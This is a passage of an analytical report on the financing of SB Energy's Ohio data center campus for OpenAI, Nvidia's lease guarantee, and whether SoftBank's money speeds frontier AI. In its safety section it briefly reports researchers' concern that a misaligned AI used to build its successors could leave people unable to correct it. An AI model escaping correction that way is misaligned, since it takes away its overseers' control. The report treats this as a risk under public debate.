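SB Energy has to pay for only part of this, because its tenants supply the servers and chips. It expects to spend $173 billion on data centers over about six years, or roughly $20 billion per IT-GW. It expects $430 billion of income from them, nearly all from OpenAI. Spread over 20 years, that is about $21.5 billion a year, or 43% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in November 2026, excluding the cost of chips to OpenAI.

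### Gas plants and surplus turbines

The existing grid can supply most of the power for the first 800 megawatts, which is about a tenth of the campus. The rest depends on 9.2 gigawatts of new gas-fired power plants costing $33 billion and on $4.2 billion of new transmission lines and other grid equipment.

Another SoftBank affiliate is developing the gas plants and the US government will own them, so SB Energy does not control them. According to SB Energy's permit application, the Department of Commerce awarded the plants funding under the trade agreement between the United States and Japan. But in its stock market prospectus, filed in September, SB Energy warned that nobody had yet financed, contracted or built them. Latitude Media thought the regional grid had too little capacity to supply the full campus without the plants. A delay to the plants would therefore delay most of OpenAI's capacity,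 even if SB Energy finished its buildings on time.

SoftBank has already lost money on power equipment. Large gas turbines have been scarce, and developers reserve them years ahead. SoftBank reserved far more than it could use, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Morningstar. The $3.7 billion equipment loss in its November results came from changes to its purchasing plans for American data center projects. Goto said SoftBank had rushed to secure scarce equipment and now had to reconsider whether it had bought the right kind.

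Ordering turbines early made some sense, since a missing one could delay buildings worth many times its price. But SoftBank lost $3.7 billion, equal to 11% of the planned cost of the Pike County gas plants, before construction of the campus began.

### Who pays if OpenAI leaves

SB Energy needs to borrow most of the cost of the campus, and its profit depends heavily on the interest rate. If it borrowed the full $173 billion and repaid it in equal instalments over 20 years, it would owe about $17.6 billion a year at 8% interest and $20.3 billion at 10%. At 10%, only about $1.2 billion of the $21.5 billion rent would be left to run the buildings. Lenders would charge a high rate, or refuse to lend, if their only protection were a promise from OpenAI.

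Nvidia therefore agreed in August to guarantee part of the campus's value. The guarantee covers the first 4.25 IT-GW, or about nine of the 17 buildings, and applies if OpenAI stops paying rent or defaults because it is insolvent. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains that SB Energy must then look for another tenant at the same price and, if it finds none, try to sell. Nvidia pays the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and what SB Energy recovers, up to a total of $105 billion.

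If the guaranteed value of the affected leases were $80 billion and a new tenant's lease were worth $50 billion, Nvidia would pay the $30 billion difference. If the new lease were worth $80 billion or more, Nvidia would pay nothing. These lease values are hypothetical, because Nvidia did not publish the guaranteed values when it announced the deal. At SB Energy's average cost, the first 4.25 IT-GW would cost about $84 billion to build. The $105 billion limit is high enough to cover that even if the buildings turned out to be worthless.

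OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia for anything it pays out. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) points out that OpenAI would owe this money only after failing to pay its rent. The promise has some value if OpenAI misses payments but survives, but little if it goes bankrupt.

The guarantee leaves several risks uncovered. It takes effect for each building only when the lease begins, from 2028, so it does not help lenders if SB Energy fails to finish construction. It ends if OpenAI exercises a right to terminate the lease, in which case SB Energy would depend on whatever compensation the lease provides. It also ends once OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, which supports State of AI's view that Nvidia is in effect lending OpenAI its own rating. In November Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, added that the guarantee applies only once financing,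 land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

The second half of the campus has no guarantor yet. Nvidia has an option to extend its support, and OpenAI must find another guarantor if Nvidia declines, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026). Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion, but its shares fell about 4.5% during trading when that figure became public in July. In return for the smaller guarantee, the campus will use Nvidia's computing equipment, with limited exceptions.

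### SB Energy's listing and OpenAI's warrants

SB Energy filed for a stock market listing on 1 September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI signed the Pike County leases. Its prospectus describes the company as "substantially dependent on OpenAI". OpenAI is the tenant for about 99% of SB Energy's contracted capacity and has invested $500 million in its shares. SB Energy has promised to buy at least $50 million of software and services from OpenAI by 2028.

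OpenAI also holds warrants, which are rights to buy SB Energy shares at a set price. They were worth about $3.6 billion when SB Energy granted them in January to secure OpenAI as a tenant, and $5.5 billion by the end of June. According to w.media's *SoftBank's AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*, some become available when SB Energy sets the price of its listing, and more as its market value passes agreed levels.

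The warrants make SB Energy's reported losses much larger than the losses from its operations. Reuters' *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026) reported a loss of $3.21 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $138.7 million. Much of that loss came from the warrants, which SB Energy records as a liability that grows as the shares it will have to hand over become more valuable. Its loss for the first nine months was only $1.9 billion, so the warrants probably lost value over the summer. Excluding the main non-cash items, SB Energy lost $117 million in those nine months.

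The warrants are in effect a discount on rent that SB Energy gives OpenAI in shares. They are worth $5.5 billion, about 1% of the rent SB Energy expects, so OpenAI is unlikely to sign the leases just to get them. But they give OpenAI a reason to announce large leases early, because such announcements can raise SB Energy's share price long before any rent is due.

SB Energy had planned to go public as early as September and hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion. The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* then reported that the company might wait until the following year. Even $7 billion would cover just 4% of its planned spending, but lenders usually want a developer to put some of its own money into a project. SB Energy had about $1 billion of freely available cash at the end of September and $1.2 billion of debt due within a year. Nvidia has committed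 another $3 billion through two share deals tied to the listing.

Anyone who buys SB Energy's shares today is betting mainly on OpenAI. Samuel Kerr, an analyst at Mergermarket, told Reuters that SB Energy lets investors profit from the sector without having to pick winners among its big customers, but that would be true of a developer with many tenants.

### The argument over circular financing

Critics say deals like these create their own demand. *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)* (Zitron, 2026) describes how Nvidia funds OpenAI, OpenAI rents Nvidia chips from cloud companies, and those companies' payments for servers eventually return to Nvidia. SoftBank is part of a similar circle in Ohio. OpenAI has said it will pay its rent to SB Energy partly with money from investors, and SoftBank is one of its largest. SoftBank could therefore invest in OpenAI, receive some of the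 money back as rent, and see its holdings in both companies rise in value because business appears to be growing.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, rejected the charge when he announced the guarantee, saying, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." He argues that AI laboratories are growing faster than their credit ratings are improving, and that other tenants will take a good site if one fails. On this view, the companies are sharing a risk that none of them could carry alone. Nvidia is well placed to take a large part of it, because $105 billion is less than two quarters of its recent profit.

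Huang's argument is weakest when Nvidia would have to pay. If OpenAI became insolvent, demand for AI compute might well have fallen, and Nvidia's profits with it. SB Energy would then need a new tenant for several gigawatts of capacity in rural Ohio, and State of AI notes that no one has ever had to re-let a campus of this kind. The guarantee moves the risk from SB Energy's lenders to Nvidia but does not make OpenAI less likely to fail.

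The demand is real to the extent that the rent comes from outside the circle. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion comes mostly from people and companies that pay to use its products, so the demand is not just an accounting effect. But that revenue is too small to cover Pike County at full size, the chips for the site, and OpenAI's research and other data centers. The leases depend on several more years of fast growth, but OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn of 2026.

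### The county's draft terms

On 18 November 2026, Pike County's commissioners approved a non-binding outline of what SB Energy would pay the area. Negotiators had finished it at 1:30 that morning, and the commissioners had never seen the full document together before the meeting, according to *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026). The county's lawyer told residents that no money would arrive until the two sides signed a final agreement.

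The largest firm figure in the outline, which Pike County (2026) published for comment, is $1.5 billion in payments in place of property tax, from which each building would be exempt for 15 years. Only $120 million is due even if SB Energy completes no buildings. The rest would come from payments of $5.4 million a year for each working building, and the total would reach $1.5 billion only if all 17 open. At SB Energy's average cost, a building would take about $9 billion to construct, although much of that would go on equipment rather than taxable real estate.

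SB Energy would pay another $300 million in three parts, as it arranges construction loans for the first, third and fifth buildings. These payments depend on a separate tax exemption for building materials. The outline also mentions $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion in guaranteed sales tax payments, but the conditions have not been settled, and SB Energy has not agreed to the proposed yearly payments to a local foundation.

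OpenAI expects the campus to create 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones. Opponents of data centers in Ohio worry about higher electricity bills and heavy water use (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). OpenAI has promised that SB Energy will pay the full cost of the grid upgrades the campus needs. It also plans a closed cooling system that reuses its water, and says that once the system is full, the site will need about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people. It has not yet published an estimate of the site's water use but says it will when the design is final.

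At the November meeting, officials also answered a question about cancer, a sensitive subject beside a former uranium plant. Negotiations over the public benefits were still continuing eleven days later, according to Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026).

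## How far SoftBank's money changes the pace of frontier AI

SoftBank can speed up the development of frontier AI, the most capable models, by giving OpenAI cash to spend now and building data centers for it to use later. How much difference either makes depends on whether others would have paid instead and whether a lack of money was holding OpenAI back.

### Cash for compute

SoftBank's last $30 billion made up about a quarter of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in its 2026 funding round. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. SoftBank's $30 billion would pay for about seven months of compute at that rate. OpenAI plans to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, according to The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute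 spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026), and SoftBank's total investment of $64.6 billion is about a tenth of that.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) found that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. If OpenAI had spent $30 billion less in 2026, its spending would have been about ten months behind its actual level. Its research would have slowed by a smaller proportion, because progress also depends on people and their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, with 60% less compute and the same staff, progress would run at roughly 66% of its normal speed (0.4^0.45).

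| Share of the $30bn that others replace | OpenAI's 2026 compute spending | Delay in compute growth | Slowdown in software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20bn | 10 months | 34% |
| Half | $35bn | 4 months | 15% |
| Nine-tenths | $47bn | 3 weeks | 3% |

The table assumes that OpenAI would have taken every missing dollar from compute, and cut research as deeply as its services to users. But OpenAI had other money. It reportedly had $130 billion in late 2026, and without SoftBank's $30 billion it would still have had $100 billion, enough to cover more than two years of losses at the 2026 rate. It had probably not yet needed to spend SoftBank's latest investment, although the money may have helped it sign larger long-term contracts. The effect on its research in 2026 was therefore probably closer to the table's last row than its first.

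The effect on the frontier was even smaller, because competitors could have used many of the chips OpenAI gave up. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1.6 million at Google DeepMind and 1.2 million at Anthropic. In April 2026, the industry could not buy enough compute to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

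### Whether other investors would have paid

SoftBank's money was hardest to replace in March 2025, when SoftBank promised OpenAI up to $30 billion, more than twice OpenAI's revenue for the year. All the other investors in the round put in $11 billion. The $7.5 billion SoftBank paid in April nearly matched the $8 billion of cash OpenAI used in 2025. Few investors would have committed so much to a company losing money so quickly.

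The early commitment also helped OpenAI order compute before its competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained in December 2025 that some companies "pull the risk dial too far". Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Altman was right to spend early and that Anthropic would suffer for its caution. But the extra compute did not keep OpenAI ahead commercially. Anthropic's annualised revenue reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, while OpenAI's was just over $40 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

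SoftBank became easier to replace as OpenAI's valuation rose during 2025, and it paid its largest instalment only at the end of December. Amazon and Nvidia joined the 2026 round, in which Nvidia was close to agreeing to invest $30 billion.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that a leading laboratory could find money elsewhere. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for its computing systems and data centers, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the program. Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if payments stopped. In November 2026, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its stock market listing, the largest on record, according to the Associated Press.

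Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported weaker demand for OpenAI's shares in April 2026 because investors thought Anthropic had spent more carefully. By late November, OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion. SoftBank was therefore most useful to OpenAI in early 2025, and by late 2026 OpenAI would have had difficulty finding another investor of its size.

### Data centers that open after 2027

The Pike County campus is due to open in stages from 2028, which may be too late to affect the next major step in AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

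If they are right, the compute behind that step will come from data centers already running or close to completion. SB Energy's site in Milam County, Texas, could contribute, but its 0.75 GW of IT capacity is less than half of the 1.9 GW OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, it would reach about 17 GW by the end of 2027, and the first 0.8 GW in Ohio would add only about 5%.

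The forecast is uncertain. It relies mainly on an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic also increased its research compute, and that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this is counted. If so, money for compute affects the pace more than METR's figure suggests.

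The Ohio campus would matter much more if the forecast is several years too early. It could also matter if the forecast is right, because 8 GW of IT capacity would let OpenAI run many more automated researchers. SoftBank would then have little influence on when such AI first arrives, but more on what OpenAI could do with it afterwards.

### Limits that money cannot quickly remove

Money also speeds up AI less when developers cannot get electricity or equipment. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice their current use, according to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. The IEA's November 2026 outlook also counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 GW. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, concludes that power grids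 now limit AI development more than chips do. Asianet Newsable's report on the IEA outlook also lists shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment.

The IEA had seen the same limits earlier in the year. Spending by five technology companies, mostly on data centers, had overtaken the world's investment in oil and gas production. Yet in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the agency kept its forecast for 2030 close to its 2025 forecast because suppliers of energy equipment and chips could not keep up. If more money could have produced data centers quickly, the forecast should have risen with the spending.

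SoftBank has run into these limits in Ohio, where most of the campus depends on unbuilt gas plants. It could buy a place in the queue for turbines but not a finished power plant.

The Information argues instead that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centers could reach 156 GW by 2030, which would take nearly $7 trillion of investment. Epoch AI's conclusion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit is compatible with this, because it covers the next few years and laboratories backed by rich suppliers. A smaller developer such as SB Energy may be unable to build without a guarantor. Money spent on turbine factories, transmission lines and chip plants could also allow faster growth later, which is why the IEA thinks there could be extra growth after 2030.

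### Safety and the ability to slow down

Son said in February 2026 that SoftBank's new investment would "accelerate OpenAI's research", according to SoftBank Group. Many safety researchers consider acceleration the main danger. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align an AI able to replace their researchers, which would mean making it reliably pursue the goals they intend. If a company used a misaligned system to build its successors, people could lose the ability to correct it. Tadepalli concludes that if research compute drives much of the acceleration, regulations that restrict that compute become more attractive.

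SoftBank has not used its investments to ask for more caution. It announced financial and corporate conditions, such as the 2025 restructuring deadline, and for the 2026 investment only "customary closing conditions". It announced no seat on OpenAI's board, no safety condition and no safety policy of its own for the AI companies it funds. SoftBank could have asked OpenAI to publish safety tests before each of the three payments in 2026, although OpenAI might have turned to other investors instead.

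SoftBank's debts do not directly force OpenAI to hurry, because OpenAI received SoftBank's money in exchange for shares and never has to repay it. A large cash reserve even makes a pause easier to afford, since OpenAI could cover its losses for years without launching a better model. But a long pause would make it harder to satisfy future investors and to pay the rent it will owe in Ohio from 2028, which its current revenue could not comfortably cover.

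SoftBank has its own reasons to oppose a slowdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, attributes the sharp fall in SoftBank's shares in September 2026 partly to calls for one. SoftBank would also benefit from an early OpenAI listing. OpenAI's decision to postpone the listing is good evidence that SoftBank does not control the company, though delaying a share sale hurts OpenAI much less than delaying a model.

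Defenders of heavy investment reply that well-funded laboratories can afford more safety work. Some of that work does need expensive compute and access to the most capable models, but safety's share of spending may be small. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

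If OpenAI spent SoftBank's $30 billion on compute, gave half to research as it did in 2025 and used the same 6% of that half for safety, about $0.9 billion would go to safety and $14.1 billion to other research. Safety researchers could do a great deal with $0.9 billion, but they would have less time to do it, because nearly sixteen times as much would go to other research, much of it to make models more capable. The argument that the investment also helps safety would be stronger if investors required a larger share for safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic expects its own figures to shift if laboratories agree to slow down together, which suggests that such shares can change.

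### If SoftBank had to sell

Analysts disagree about whether a disappointment at OpenAI could force SoftBank to sell assets. Richard Windsor, founder of the research firm Radio Free Mobile, warned in June 2026 that such a disappointment would probably cause a liquidity crisis, in which SoftBank would run short of cash even if it owned more than it owed. Richard Kaye, a portfolio manager at Comgest, expected a one-off write-down that SoftBank's other holdings could absorb, according to 赵, in *单日大跌超10%，软银重押OpenAI的代价开始显现？*. Kaye's case was stronger in June, before SoftBank's shares fell by about 60% and its borrowing costs rose. SoftBank also offered lenders a corporate guarantee on its $10 billion OpenAI-linked loan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*. Such a guarantee would let lenders claim against the whole group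 if OpenAI's shares lost their value.

SoftBank would probably sell Arm and other listed shares before its OpenAI stake. That stake is worth about $110 billion at the price of OpenAI's last funding round, more than Anthropic raised in its listing. Selling that much quickly and privately would require a steep discount.

OpenAI would keep the cash it had already received, since a sale would move existing shares from one investor to another. But new investors would use the discounted price as a reference when OpenAI next raised money. At a valuation of $852 billion before new money, raising $20 billion would dilute existing shareholders by 2.3%. At half that valuation, it would dilute them by 4.5%, which is unwelcome but manageable. Losing SoftBank as a future investor would hurt OpenAI more, as would delays in Ohio if SB Energy could no longer rely on its parent.

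The direct effect on overall AI funding would be modest. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend $770 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), about 26 times what SoftBank gave OpenAI that year. The greater danger is that lenders would become more cautious with everyone. Even the cloud companies increasingly need outside money. Five of them were on course to be spending more than their operations brought in by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

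Higher interest rates would most hurt laboratories and developers without a rich guarantor. Anthropic's lenders already charged 8.5% on the part of its chip financing that Broadcom did not back, and 5.75% on most of the rest. Google could keep building for longer than OpenAI, so a credit crisis might slow frontier AI and concentrate it in fewer companies. Such a slowdown would be a poor substitute for a planned pause, because a laboratory running out of money would have strong reasons to cut safety work and release its next model early.
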